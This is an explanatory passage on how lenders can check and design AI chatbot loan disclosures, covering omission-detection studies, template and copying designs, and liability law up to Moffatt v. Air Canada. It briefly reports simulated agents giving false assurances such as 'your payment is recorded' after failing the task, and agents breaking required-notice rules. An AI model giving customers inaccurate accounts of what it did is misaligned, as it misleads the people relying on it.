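### Additions are easier to spot than gaps

Language models are surprisingly bad at spotting missing text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 tests used poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. A few lines of ordinary code could solve all of them.

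The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 score of 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6%. F1 combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its answers that were correct. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, three models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores for deletions were 56.9% lower on average.

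The models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, at least on poems and numbers. This is a problem for checking disclosures, which are more likely to lack one item than half of them.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deleted lines because they process text by relating each word to the others, and a deleted line leaves no words to relate to. When they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without extra reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the marker also showed where each gap was. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably be much better at comparing two texts.

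But a judge of real conversations has no complete copy to compare them with, and judges still had this weakness in that harder setting in August 2026. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines the notes that AI "scribes" write from recordings of medical consultations. Fox works for Composo, which evaluates AI output and so has an interest in showing that ordinary judges fall short.

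The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact, and in 202 it was something added or altered. They tested eight versions of a judge, which differed in whether the judge checked only accuracy or also completeness, answered yes or no or gave a score, and answered once or eight times.

Each version's paired discrimination is how often the judge scored the faulty note below its correct counterpart, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. The eight versions reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

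Better prompts helped only a little. Composo's production judge had an instruction that omissions are not errors. Removing it did not improve detection, but adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised the share of faulty notes the judge flagged from 13.1% to 25.6%. The share of complete notes it wrongly flagged stayed at 12.1%. Automatic prompt optimisation produced no gain that carried over to new notes.

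The researchers recovered much more when they had the software list the facts established in the consultation and check whether the note contained each one, rather than asking it whether anything was missing. One version used a series of separate model calls and cost about 45 cents a note. The other used a single long prompt to a model with room to reason and cost about 5 cents.

| Checker | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it wrongly flagged |
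|---|---|---|
| Judge giving a score, best version | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Judge answering yes or no on accuracy and completeness, best version | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List and check, separate calls | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

A further test separated the effect of the list from that of the individual checks. When the judge received the list but still gave one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. When it marked each fact as present or absent, its discrimination reached 0.786. The list alone therefore explains about 30% of the gain.

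How the software combines the verdicts also matters. A note had about 38 facts to check, so one missing fact barely changed the average. At the same rate of false alarms, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions in a held-out set of notes, while flagging any note with a critical fact judged absent caught 20.6%. Similarly, an incomplete loan disclosure that covers seven of eight items would still average 88%.

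Even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the faulty notes. When the removed fact still appeared under another heading in the note, the separate calls caught none of 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. Checking a list also made the separate calls worse at spotting additions, with a paired discrimination of 0.66, so a business would also need an ordinary judge to catch them.

The settings did not carry over to real notes either. On notes from commercial scribes, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of those with a confirmed omission but also 44.2% of those without one. After the researchers reset its threshold, it caught 32.2% with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, compared with 29.9% and 9.8% for an ordinary judge.

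In another study, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, but only a quarter to a third of each. So the imbalance seems to come from the machine judges rather than the task of reviewing.

### Why a statutory list makes the job easier

Because a consultation does not come with a list of the facts that the note must contain, one model had to write a list for each consultation and another had to decide which facts were critical. When two leading models graded the facts without written guidance, they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

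For a loan, the law specifies which items the lender must disclose. The list is the same in every conversation, and the lender's system holds the correct value of each item. A checker can therefore skip two of the hardest steps in the clinical study and only has to check eight known items. It would probably do considerably better than 36.9% on this task, although none of these studies tested loan conversations.

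The closest evidence comes from privacy policies, which must contain the items listed in Article 13 of the GDPR. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could check ten policies against that list. Their F1 scores were between 85% and 94%, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 48% for an older tool built for the task. When the models were asked the open question of whether the same policies contained any contradictions, only 9% to 26% of those they reported were real. Ten policies is a small sample, but the difference between the two tasks is consistent with the clinical study.

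Older software can also do well when checking a fixed list of requirements. *LADFA* (2026) reports that an earlier tool found 45 of the 47 gaps in 24 privacy policies. *Judging by the Rules* (2025) describes a system that tests companies' modern slavery statements against each legal criterion. Companies worldwide have published more than 80,000 of these statements, often mixing the required content with promotional language, as a sales chatbot might.

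A checker can still accept text that only implies a disclosure. The models in the privacy study credited a policy with disclosing the right to see one's data because it said that the company verifies a person's identity before granting access, although few customers would learn about the right that way. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of omissions by customer service agents. Their checker could mark an item as present only if it quoted the agent's exact words, and implied items counted as absent. *Beyond GDPR* (2026) also requires exact quotations and uses simple pattern matching to find a policy's date.

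The methods can be combined by having an LLM quote the transcript. For each of the eight loan items, the LLM finds the sentence that discloses it, exact matching confirms that the sentence is in the transcript, and a program compares the figure with the contract and the time of disclosure with the time of signing. *INSURE-Dial* (2026), a benchmark of insurance calls, also accounts for timing, because auditors usually want to know where in a call the agent met a duty and whether the order was right. In the example message, the LLM would find no sentence about the late fee to quote, so that item would fail.

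The approach suits duties that apply to every borrower. It is weaker for duties triggered by an event, such as a customer mentioning money trouble, because the checker first has to detect the event. It does not suit individual explanations, which have no fixed list to check against.

### How many alarms, and how many samples?

A checker's error rates can look acceptable until someone multiplies them by the number of conversations. Suppose 2% of 100,000 conversations lack a required item, and the lender uses a checker with the clinical study's better detection rate:

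- Conversations with an omission: 2% × 100,000 = 2,000
- Omissions that the checker finds: 36.9% × 2,000 = 738
- Complete conversations: 98,000
- Complete conversations that it wrongly flags: 6.2% × 98,000 = 6,076

Staff would have 6,814 conversations to read, of which about 11% would contain a real omission, and 1,262 omissions would go undetected. This is still better than reading the same number of conversations at random, which would turn up only about 136 omissions. The checker with separate calls would find fewer omissions (492) but raise only 2,646 false alarms.

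When faults are rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines the workload. If 2,000 of 100,000 disclosures had omissions, a checker that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would find 1,800 faulty disclosures and raise 980 false alarms.

False alarms are less of a problem if the check runs before the borrower signs, because the software could respond to every alarm by showing the official form again, without involving staff. Most of the borrowers who saw it twice would not have needed to, which adds a little to the overload that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe, but catching a missing late fee before signing is worth the extra reading.

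A lender can also estimate its failure rate by having people read a random sample. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n conversations are all free of faults is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no faults in 300 conversations, the lender can conclude that the failure rate is probably below 1%, but not that it is zero. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the lender would need 3,000 faultless conversations. If the reviewers find one fault in 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

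This calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every omission. If they catch only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). If the checker, which catches 36.9% of omissions, replaced a careful human reader and found none in 300 conversations, that would show only that the failure rate is below 2.7%. The sample also has to include enough conversations with customers in a hurry, and the lender has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

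### Checking the consumer instead of the text

All these methods check what the chatbot said. Under an outcome standard such as the Consumer Duty, a firm also has to consider what the customer understood. The most direct way to find out is to ask. Before the borrower signs, the chatbot could ask how much they would repay in total, what happens if they pay late, and what they would have to do after withdrawing. A borrower who answers "nothing" to the last question has probably heard that they can withdraw "at no cost".

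Questions that test a borrower's understanding of the loan terms can reveal an omission even if the software missed it, since a borrower who never heard of the late fee will struggle to say how much it is. They can also show that a borrower didn't take in a complete and accurate disclosure. But they take time, and some customers will guess or resent being tested. A lender that questions only a sample of customers after the sale will find problems in its wording, but too late to help those customers.

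The FCA's March review, *Consumer understanding* (2026), gives examples of what firms do, drawing on a survey of 38 firms in insurance, banking, payments, consumer finance and speculative trading, and on other supervisory evidence. One small firm phoned customers after the sale to check that they understood their monthly payments, the length of the contract and what to do if they fell behind. Another tested its arrears letters and renewal page every fortnight with three to five customers, asking them to read back key elements with the documents in front of them.

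A third firm tested all its new product communications on customers in vulnerable circumstances and redrafted them until people recalled at least 80% of the key points correctly. The target, which the firm set itself, is reasonable given that readers of the FTC economists' much-improved mortgage form also answered 80% of questions correctly with the form in front of them. But someone who recalls 80% of the eight loan items has forgotten one or two, and the late fee may be one of them.

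The review also found that some firms said they had tested their communications but had little evidence of it, and that others never checked whether their changes had worked. Several treated sales figures or a lack of complaints as proof that customers understood, but the FCA does not accept either as reliable evidence.

Satisfaction is no better as a measure. In Meyer and colleagues' simulated electricity calls, the model playing the caller reported satisfaction in 2,072 calls, but the agent had failed the task in 54.2% of them. Like real customers, the simulated caller heard assurances such as "your payment is recorded" but could not see whether they were true.

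The FCA followed this in July with a review of how firms monitor what happens to their customers. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026), the regulator allows smaller firms to rely on a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and deal with harm. A small lender might combine a few comprehension questions with a program that checks every conversation for the eight required items. The questions cannot replace the program, because a borrower may understand the loan from a comparison site even if the lender's chatbot left out a legally required item.

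## Should the disclosure be fixed text, a filled template or free generation?

Automated checkers miss many omissions, so a lender has good reason to limit what the model can get wrong in the first place. Five designs differ in how much of the work they leave to the model:

- Fixed display: software shows approved text at a set point, and the model never touches it.
- Triggered text: the model chooses the moment, and software supplies the approved words.
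- Filled template: software supplies approved sentences and fills their slots from the lender's records.
- Copying: the lender puts the approved text in the model's input and tells the model to reproduce it.
- Checked generation: the model writes the disclosure, and a checker approves or rejects it.

A working system can combine several of these.

### Fixed display

For the 6,000 euro loan, the lender could keep the signing button inactive until its software has shown the standard form and emailed a copy. The software logs the form's version and the time. The chatbot can discuss anything, but it cannot reword, skip or delay the form. This ensures that the consumer gets the exact words, in full and on time, with a copy to keep. Whether the form conveys the right meaning still depends on how well the lawyers drafted it.

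The design fails when the disclosure is tied to the wrong event. If a shop attaches its notice to the checkout page and later lets customers order inside the chat, those customers never see the notice. The text can also become outdated. If a lender raises its late fee to 30 euros and forgets to update the form, every borrower is told the wrong fee, although an error that affects everyone is easy to find.

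Disclosures are harder to deliver by phone because many voice systems stop talking when the caller speaks. A caller who interrupts may hear "You may withdraw within 14 days" but miss the duty to repay, so the log should record how much of the notice the system played.

Some disclosures are triggered by what a customer says, so their text can't be attached to a button. For example, a bank must give the Regulation E notice about written confirmation when a customer phones to report an unauthorised payment, and only a person or system following the conversation can tell when the notice is due.

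### Letting the model choose the moment

With triggered text, the model has a list of approved statements and a command for showing each one. The wording is safe, but completeness and timing depend on the model. It may never issue the command, as in the TriggerBench tests, where models often failed to raise a matter that nobody had asked about. It may also issue the wrong one. For example, a borrower who asks about "getting out of the loan early" may want to repay in month ten, long after the 14-day right to withdraw has expired. If the model shows the withdrawal notice, the text is correctly worded but doesn't answer the borrower's question.

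A gate can catch the missing command by refusing to open the signing page until the log contains every required text. But a gate enforces only what it checks. In simulated customer-service calls run by Yu and colleagues, agents could by default only draft a claim or dispute, and software submitted it once the customer had confirmed the details. The software did not check for required notices, and agents often broke the rules requiring them. With this gate, 20.8% of GPT-5.4's runs passed both the result and the process checks. When it could submit directly, and the graders ignored the rules about submission itself, 18.3% passed, a difference small enough to be chance.

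Ordinary code would have had trouble blocking most of the faulty runs. Of the 466 runs that reached the right result by a faulty process, 329 failed only on points that needed an LLM judge. The agents gave notices in their own words, and the grading notes for one banking task did not require exact disclosure text. If the agents had triggered approved notices instead, a program could have checked the log for them.

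### A debt collector with a fixed list of sentences

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues' Thai voice agent combines triggered text with templates. Each creditor's procedure is in one machine-readable document, which lists the stages of the call, the sentences the agent may use at each stage, the software tools it can call and the rules it must follow. The largest procedure they tested had 15 stages, 35 rules and a catalogue of 57 approved entries.

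To speak, the model picks one or more identification numbers from the catalogue. Software looks up the matching sentences, fills in details such as the balance from its own records and passes the text to the speech system. The model supplies no words, so it cannot threaten a debtor unless the catalogue contains a threat. The document can also restrict the tools, for example by stopping the model from looking up the account until the caller has confirmed their name.

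Compliance staff can therefore read a finite list instead of sampling thousands of calls. They still have to consider sequences, because two harmless sentences can mislead together, and 57 entries make 3,192 ordered pairs. For example, "Thank you, that is all we need" is fine in general, but a debtor who has just disputed the debt could take it to mean the matter is closed.

Creditors write different procedures and keep revising them, so the company wanted to train one model that could follow a procedure it had never seen. The researchers started with eight base procedures, four for debt collection and four for other calls such as appointment reminders. They generated 340 variants of these by changing tool names, the limit on payment requests, the point at which the agent checks identity and the number of alternative phrasings. They then set aside every variant of one base procedure, which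 left 297 for training.

A program followed each procedure to generate the agent's side of the training conversations, while another part of the generator favoured customer responses that had come up less often. The researchers shuffled and renumbered the catalogue for every conversation. Otherwise, the model could have memorised that number 12 was the greeting instead of reading the sentences. Training took about five hours on one graphics processor.

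The 43 test calls followed four procedures that the model had not seen. Three of these had close relatives in the training set.

| Test procedures | Calls | No failures before training | No failures after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with relatives in the training set | 22 | 7 | 22 |
| One from the family set aside | 21 | 8 | 18 |

The trained agent therefore failed in 14% of calls under the wholly unfamiliar procedure and 7% overall. Whether it made the required points matters more for disclosures. Before training, it made 146 of the 157 specific points that the procedures required across the 43 calls. After training, it made all 157 in the right order. The remaining errors were missing tool steps and incorrect records of how the call ended.

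Zero misses in 157 points is encouraging, but by the 3/n rule a miss rate of about 2% per point is still plausible. The upper limit is probably higher because points in the same call are not independent. The callers were simulated and their words arrived as text, so the agent never dealt with a bad line or a misheard name. The automated tests covered only rules that software can check, which were 8 of the 35 in the largest procedure.

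The researchers also audited the procedure documents and found 11 defects. In about 1% of the generated conversations, a repair step disclosed the balance to a caller whose identity nobody had verified, which Thai law forbids. In 15%, a repair example inserted an amount the caller had never mentioned. The automated tests missed three of the defects, including one that recorded a call as successful when the caller was silent, because the tests and the training material were generated from the same documents. An approved list removes the risk of bad sentences, but a mistake in the procedure can still affect the agent's behaviour and its test scores.

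### Filled templates

A template for the example loan could read "You will make [number] monthly payments of [amount], or [total] in all." If a record is missing, the software can block any sentence with an empty slot. This makes completeness easy to enforce, but the number in a slot can still be wrong.

A filled template can also show an old total when a borrower switches from 36 months to 48. If the software takes the number of payments and the instalment from the new quote but the total from the old one, the borrower reads "You will make 48 monthly payments of 151.02 euros, or 6,929.28 euros in all." Each figure comes from a genuine record, but 48 times 151.02 is 7,248.96, so a program could catch the mistake before the borrower sees it. A better fix is to give each quote an identification number and fill all the slots from the same quote.

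Filling the template's slots from the customer's record does not help when the record is misleading, as when the electricity company's account tool reported zero for customers who were behind on an instalment plan. Some systems let the model write the slot values, which loses most of the template's benefit because the figures are then open to the same errors as in free generation.

### Why not ask the model to copy the text?

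Having the model copy the disclosure is the easiest design to build. The lender pastes the approved statement into the model's instructions and adds "reproduce this word for word". This will probably work every time in a demonstration.

Inserting stored text is still safer than having a model copy it, because the software inserts the same characters every time. A model predicts each token of the copy, with some chance of error each time. If that chance is ε, a statement of T tokens comes out perfect with probability (1 − ε)^T. For a 250-token statement and an error rate of one in 100,000 tokens, this gives 99.75%, so about 250 of 100,000 borrowers would receive an altered text. The errors may also be plausible, such as "can" in place of "must". A model can also shorten the statement if a customer asks for the short version, which can't happen when software inserts the stored text.

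Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how well models copy hard material in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*. They gave 11 models lists of 100, 300 or 500 numbers, each with 20 decimal places, and asked for computer code containing every number exactly. With 100 numbers, 909 of 2,200 attempts were perfect, but with 300 or 500, none of 4,400 were. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied all 100 numbers every time, but its median attempt at 500 copied 205. More than half of all attempts at 500 contained none of the numbers.

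A loan disclosure is much shorter than 300 long decimals, and its grammar helps the model reproduce it correctly. Output length limits may also have caused some of the failures. The researchers advise having the model plan the work and ordinary software produce and check the exact output.

The software step should be compulsory, though. When Laban and colleagues gave models tools for their document-editing tasks, the results did not improve.

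Newer and larger models copy ordinary text very well. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang et al., 2026) reports that leading models copy random text almost flawlessly but sometimes overrun or stop early when the text contains long runs of the same letter. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models in June 2026 on strings of two symbols and lists of 200 to 500 readings from simulated physics experiments, all deliberately repetitive. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew, often to well below 50%. Three of the models ran with reasoning turned off or set low.

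Wen and colleagues' explanation is relevant to contracts. Rather than only tracking its position, a model copying text seems to rely partly on matching the last few tokens it wrote with the same sequence in the source and continuing from there. If the sequence occurs twice, the model can continue from the wrong place. A credit agreement might contain "within 30 days of giving notice" in a clause on withdrawal and again in one on early repayment, and a model copying one clause could continue with the other. The repayment schedule, which repeats 192.48 euros in 36 rows, could cause the same error, although it is far shorter than the strings in these tests.

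### CopyGen

Developers can also try to make copying more reliable. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents CopyGen, a small add-on that controls three decisions and leaves the language model unchanged.

1. **When to enter copying.** At each step, the software looks for the longest run of tokens at the end of the model's output that also appears in the source. If the run is shorter than five tokens, the model carries on writing normally. Otherwise, a small trained network looks at the length of the match and the model's internal state, and decides whether to start copying.
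2. **How far to copy.** A second network proposes a length, and the software takes that many tokens from the source as a candidate. On scientific articles, the median proposal with one of the models was 197 tokens.
3. **When to stop.** The software runs the candidate through the language model and computes a margin for each token, which is the model's score for the source token minus its score for the best alternative. Correctly copied tokens mostly have large margins, while errors cluster near zero. A third network raises or lowers each margin slightly. The software keeps tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin is not above zero. In the same test, the median length it kept was 140.

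The correction has to work in both directions, because a model can stop copying the source too early or continue too long. In one case, a model asked for a laboratory procedure stopped copying after the first sentence, when the margin fell below zero at "Control", the first word of the next sentence. CopyGen raised the margin, and the copy continued. A loan chatbot would make the same mistake if it stopped after "You may withdraw within 14 days."

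The contract test used 141 excerpts from company filings. The model had to find the requested clauses and return them exactly, including headings and numbering, in a structured format. The three main models were small, with about four or eight billion parameters. The table gives the share of exact matches.

| Model | Unaided | With CopyGen | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
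| Qwen3-4B | 5.7% | 13.5% | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 34.8% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

CopyGen improved accuracy on contracts, but fine-tuning on 658 contract examples improved it far more. After fine-tuning, CopyGen barely improved accuracy further, though it made generation several times faster. CopyGen also needs suitable training material. Training it only on scientific papers and computer code did not improve Qwen3-8B's score on contracts.

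Among commercial models without CopyGen, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 56.0% of the contract tasks exactly right, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 41.8% and GPT-4.1-nano 33.3%. The last two are small, inexpensive models, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also copied 99.2% of long random strings correctly, which suggests that its contract errors came mostly from misjudging where a clause began and ended, or from the output format. The task would be easier if the lender marked the statement clearly. But even the best-scoring system in the table got 2 of 141 clauses wrong, and inserting the text directly would avoid those errors.

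### Free generation with a checker

In checked generation, the model drafts a disclosure from the contract, and a checker tests it for the required items and for false claims before the borrower sees it. If the draft fails, the software can generate another or show the official form. Checking makes failures rarer, by an amount that depends on the checker, but it doesn't guarantee any of the six lines of fidelity.

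Redrafting doesn't remove the faults that the checker cannot see. If a share p of drafts is faulty and the checker catches a share d of those, then among the drafts that pass, the faulty share is

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

If 2% of drafts lacked an item and the checker caught 36.9% of them, as the clinical checker did, about 1.3% of approved disclosures would still be incomplete, no matter how many times the model could redraft rejected ones. This assumes that the checker never rejects a good draft, but allowing for false alarms barely changes the result.

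The Thai collector's agent has about a second for each spoken turn, which leaves little time for a second model to read the draft. A text chat allows more time.

Free generation is still the only design of the five that can answer a question nobody anticipated. A borrower who asks what happens to their loan if they lose their job in month ten needs an answer based on their contract and circumstances, and no catalogue will contain every such answer.

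### When the chat undermines the fixed text

The main weakness of fixed text is that a chatbot can contradict or bury it without changing a word. If the chatbot adds a message below the form promising that signing carries no risk, the software's log will still show full compliance, but the lender may be legally responsible for the added message.

Businesses sometimes write this kind of reassurance into the instructions. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes an agent whose prompt forbids it to invent offers or guarantee unapproved outcomes, but tells it to reassure hesitant customers that they can cancel within a trial period. That may be true and helpful for a trial subscription, but a lender that reused the script for a loan would encourage borrowers to assume they can withdraw for free.

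A clear notice may not counteract a persuasive conversation. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people still picked a promoted book after a warning and a clear label.

Burying the disclosure is easier to prevent than contradicting it. The lender can put the form in a panel that new messages do not push off the screen, and keep the chatbot silent until the borrower closes the panel. On a call, the software can replay the notice from the start of the sentence the caller interrupted. A contradiction, however, may come long before the notice. A borrower who reads "you can always cancel for free" at the start of the chat may still believe this when reading the form ten minutes later, so a checker has to cover the whole conversation.

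### A fixed statement with a generated explanation

The obvious compromise is to keep the required statement fixed and let the model explain it. For the example loan, this could work as follows:

1. Software fills the standard form from one quote and shows it.
2. The model answers the borrower's questions in separate messages, with the form and the contract in its input.
3. Where the model needs a figure, it writes a slot name such as "late fee", and software inserts 25 euros.
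4. A checker compares each answer with the form before the borrower sees it, and blocks anything that conflicts.
5. The signing button stays inactive until the log shows that the form appeared and the borrower had time to read it.

Separate messages matter because Regulation Z and the EU credit directive both keep the required information apart from anything extra.

This hybrid also makes the checker's task easier. In the study of medical notes, LLM judges were far better at spotting false additions than omissions. Since the form already contains all eight required items, the checker mainly has to look for answers that conflict with it.

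None of these experiments tested the full hybrid. The Thai agent never generates speech, so it provides no evidence on explanations. The nearest evidence is the FCA's savings pilot, in which adding a chatbot to a written page did not help. That chatbot could give only prepared answers, and one that responds to the borrower's own question may do better, as in *RELAY*. The benefit of the generated part is uncertain, while each extra message adds some risk of a contradiction.

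A more basic difficulty is that many borrowers will read only the chat. The lender will have disclosed the late fee on the form, but these borrowers will still not know about it. One remedy is to start every explanation with a short fixed summary, such as the total cost and the duty to repay after withdrawing, and let the model write the rest. This shortens what the borrower has to read and uses fixed text for the two facts most likely to cause harm if misstated.

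### Which design suits which rule?

The best design depends on whether the law requires specific words, specific facts, consumer understanding or an individual explanation. In the table, "measured" ratings are supported by tests, and "reasoned" ratings follow from how the design works. None of the tests used a lender's live disclosures. The measured ratings draw on the Thai collection calls, the contract-copying results, the medical-note checkers, the comprehension tests of mortgage forms, the FCA's loan and savings experiments, and *RELAY*.

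| Design | Prescribed wording | Prescribed content | Outcome standard | Individual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed display | Best fit (reasoned) | Good if the facts are the same for everyone (reasoned) | Depends on how clear the text is (measured) | Unsuitable (reasoned) |
| Triggered text | Good with a gate (measured for delivery, reasoned for the gate) | Good with a gate (measured for delivery, reasoned for the gate) | Depends on how clear the text is (measured) | Only for common questions (reasoned) |
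| Filled template | Good where the law allows slots (reasoned) | Best fit (reasoned) | Good for costs, since adding totals improved choices (measured) | Good for refusal letters if the records hold the real reasons (reasoned) |
| Copying | Worse than inserting the text (measured) | Acceptable for short texts if software compares the result (reasoned) | No better than inserting the text (reasoned) | Unsuitable (reasoned) |
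| Checked generation | Unsuitable (reasoned) | Risky, because checkers miss omissions (measured) | Mixed results (measured) | Good if the model has the real facts (reasoned) |
| Fixed statement with generated explanation | Good if the chat does not contradict it (reasoned) | Good if the chat does not contradict it (reasoned) | Promising, but a page with a chatbot did no better than the page alone (measured) | Best fit (reasoned) |

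## Who is liable when the wording deviates?

Even a fixed form with a generated explanation will sometimes leave a borrower with wrong information, and three bodies of law may then apply. Disclosure statutes penalise a business for departing from the required text or facts, sometimes even if nobody noticed. The law on misleading statements covers the business's other communications, including chat messages. Contract law determines whether the customer can hold the business to what its chatbot promised.

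### Errors in the required disclosure

Under the US Truth in Lending Act, a borrower can sue for actual losses, legal costs and statutory damages, which are set by a formula and require no proof of loss. For an ordinary instalment loan, statutory damages are twice the finance charge, with a minimum of $200 and a maximum of $2,000. For the dollar version of the example loan, that is 2 × $929.28, or $1,858.56.

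Lenders are not liable for errors within Regulation Z's tolerances, which are an eighth of a percentage point for the APR and, on a loan of this size, $10 for the finance charge. Only some items carry statutory damages, including the finance charge, the APR, the total of payments and the payment schedule. For errors in the late fee or the short descriptions of each term, a borrower has to prove an actual loss. Since *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a plaintiff in federal court must also show concrete harm, so someone who never read the wrong figure may have no federal case.

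In a class action, statutory damages are capped at $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A template error that reached 100,000 borrowers would cost the lender at most $10 per borrower in statutory damages. When AI writes each disclosure freely, the errors differ from one borrower to the next, which makes a class action harder to bring. The lender then faces individual claims of up to $2,000 from the few people who notice.

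A lender that uses a government model form is treated as complying with the disclosure rules, except for the numbers. It keeps this protection if it deletes items that do not apply, or rearranges the form without making it less clear. If a language model rewords the form, the lender loses the protection and has to persuade a court that the new text satisfies the regulation, though the rewording is not itself a breach. US debt collectors have slightly more room, because they keep their safe harbour if the notice stays "substantially similar" to the official one.

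Lenders also have two defences for honest mistakes. One applies if the lender discovers the error first, tells the borrower within 60 days and adjusts the account so that the borrower pays no more than the disclosure stated. The other covers unintentional errors that happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid them. The statute lists computer malfunctions and programming mistakes among its examples and excludes mistakes about what the law requires.

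A hallucinated APR does not fit these examples neatly, because a small chance of error is part of how the software works rather than a malfunction. The argument would probably be about the lender's procedures. A lender that launched a chatbot knowing that it omitted an item in 1% of test conversations would struggle to show that its procedures were adequate, especially since software could have inserted the stored text instead.

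The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act allows up to $1,000 in statutory damages and contains a similar defence. In *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010), the Supreme Court held that this defence does not cover misreadings of the act itself. A collector could therefore plead it if a voice agent garbled a figure despite daily checks, but not if the collector's lawyers wrongly decided that the agent need not identify itself.

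### Unenforceable loans and lost interest

British and European law more often limits what the lender can collect on the loan. If an agreement under the UK's Consumer Credit Act leaves out or misstates required information, the lender may need a court's permission to enforce it. The court considers how much the error harmed the borrower and how far the lender was to blame, and it can reduce the debt.

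The rule was once harsher. In *Wilson v First County Trust* (2003), a pawnbroker added a £250 document fee to a £5,000 loan and stated the amount of credit as £5,250. This error made the agreement unenforceable, and the borrower never had to repay. Parliament removed this absolute bar for agreements made from April 2007, but the rules on default notices are still strict. In *Woodchester v Swain* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a notice overstating the arrears was invalid. If a model wrote a wrong total into a batch of notices, the lender could be unable to enforce any of those debts until it served correct ones.

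The government intends to repeal most of this. Freeths' *Reforming the Consumer Credit Act* lists three sanctions due to be removed: unenforceability without a court order, unenforceability until the lender fixes the breach, and the loss of interest and default charges. HM Treasury considers them disproportionate now that the FCA can supervise lenders and the Financial Ombudsman Service can hear complaints. The Financial Inclusion and Markets Centre's *HM Treasury Consumer Credit Act Reform* objects that the government has sided with the industry. Borrowers stand to lose some protection, because a defective document can currently be a defence in court, whereas the Consumer Duty gives them no right to sue. KPMG expects no tangible change before late 2027.

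According to Linklaters' *Reform of the Consumer Credit Act*, the protections that will survive for now include the court's power over unfair credit relationships and section 56. Section 56 makes a lender answerable for what a dealer says when arranging the finance, presumably including what the dealer's chatbot says.

EU law lets national governments set the penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. In several countries, the lender forfeits its interest and charges. In *Home Credit Slovakia* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice accepted this penalty where the missing information could affect the consumer's ability to judge the extent of the debt, but not for lesser omissions. In *Lexitor* (2025), it allowed the same total forfeiture for any breach that meets this test, regardless of its seriousness. For the example loan, the lender would lose 929 euros of interest, about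 half of the American maximum.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Most chatbot errors will occur in ordinary conversation, outside the required document. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, issued the best-known ruling on such errors in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it said that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and another back, and applied for the refund six days after the first purchase. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

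The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. The tribunal found one in their commercial relationship.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. The company made it negligently. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
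5. The reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information its agents, servants or representatives gave, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot is just part of the company's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, since customers should not have to check one page against another.

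The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Based on its own line items, the damages should have been C$670.88, but it made two C$10 errors in adding up the fares.

The decision has limited authority. In Daly's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), an email exchange among private-law scholars, one participant calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. The decision is also narrower than the headlines suggested, because the tribunal applied a reasonable-care test and Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a stronger defence.

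### Unfair, deceptive or abusive in the United States

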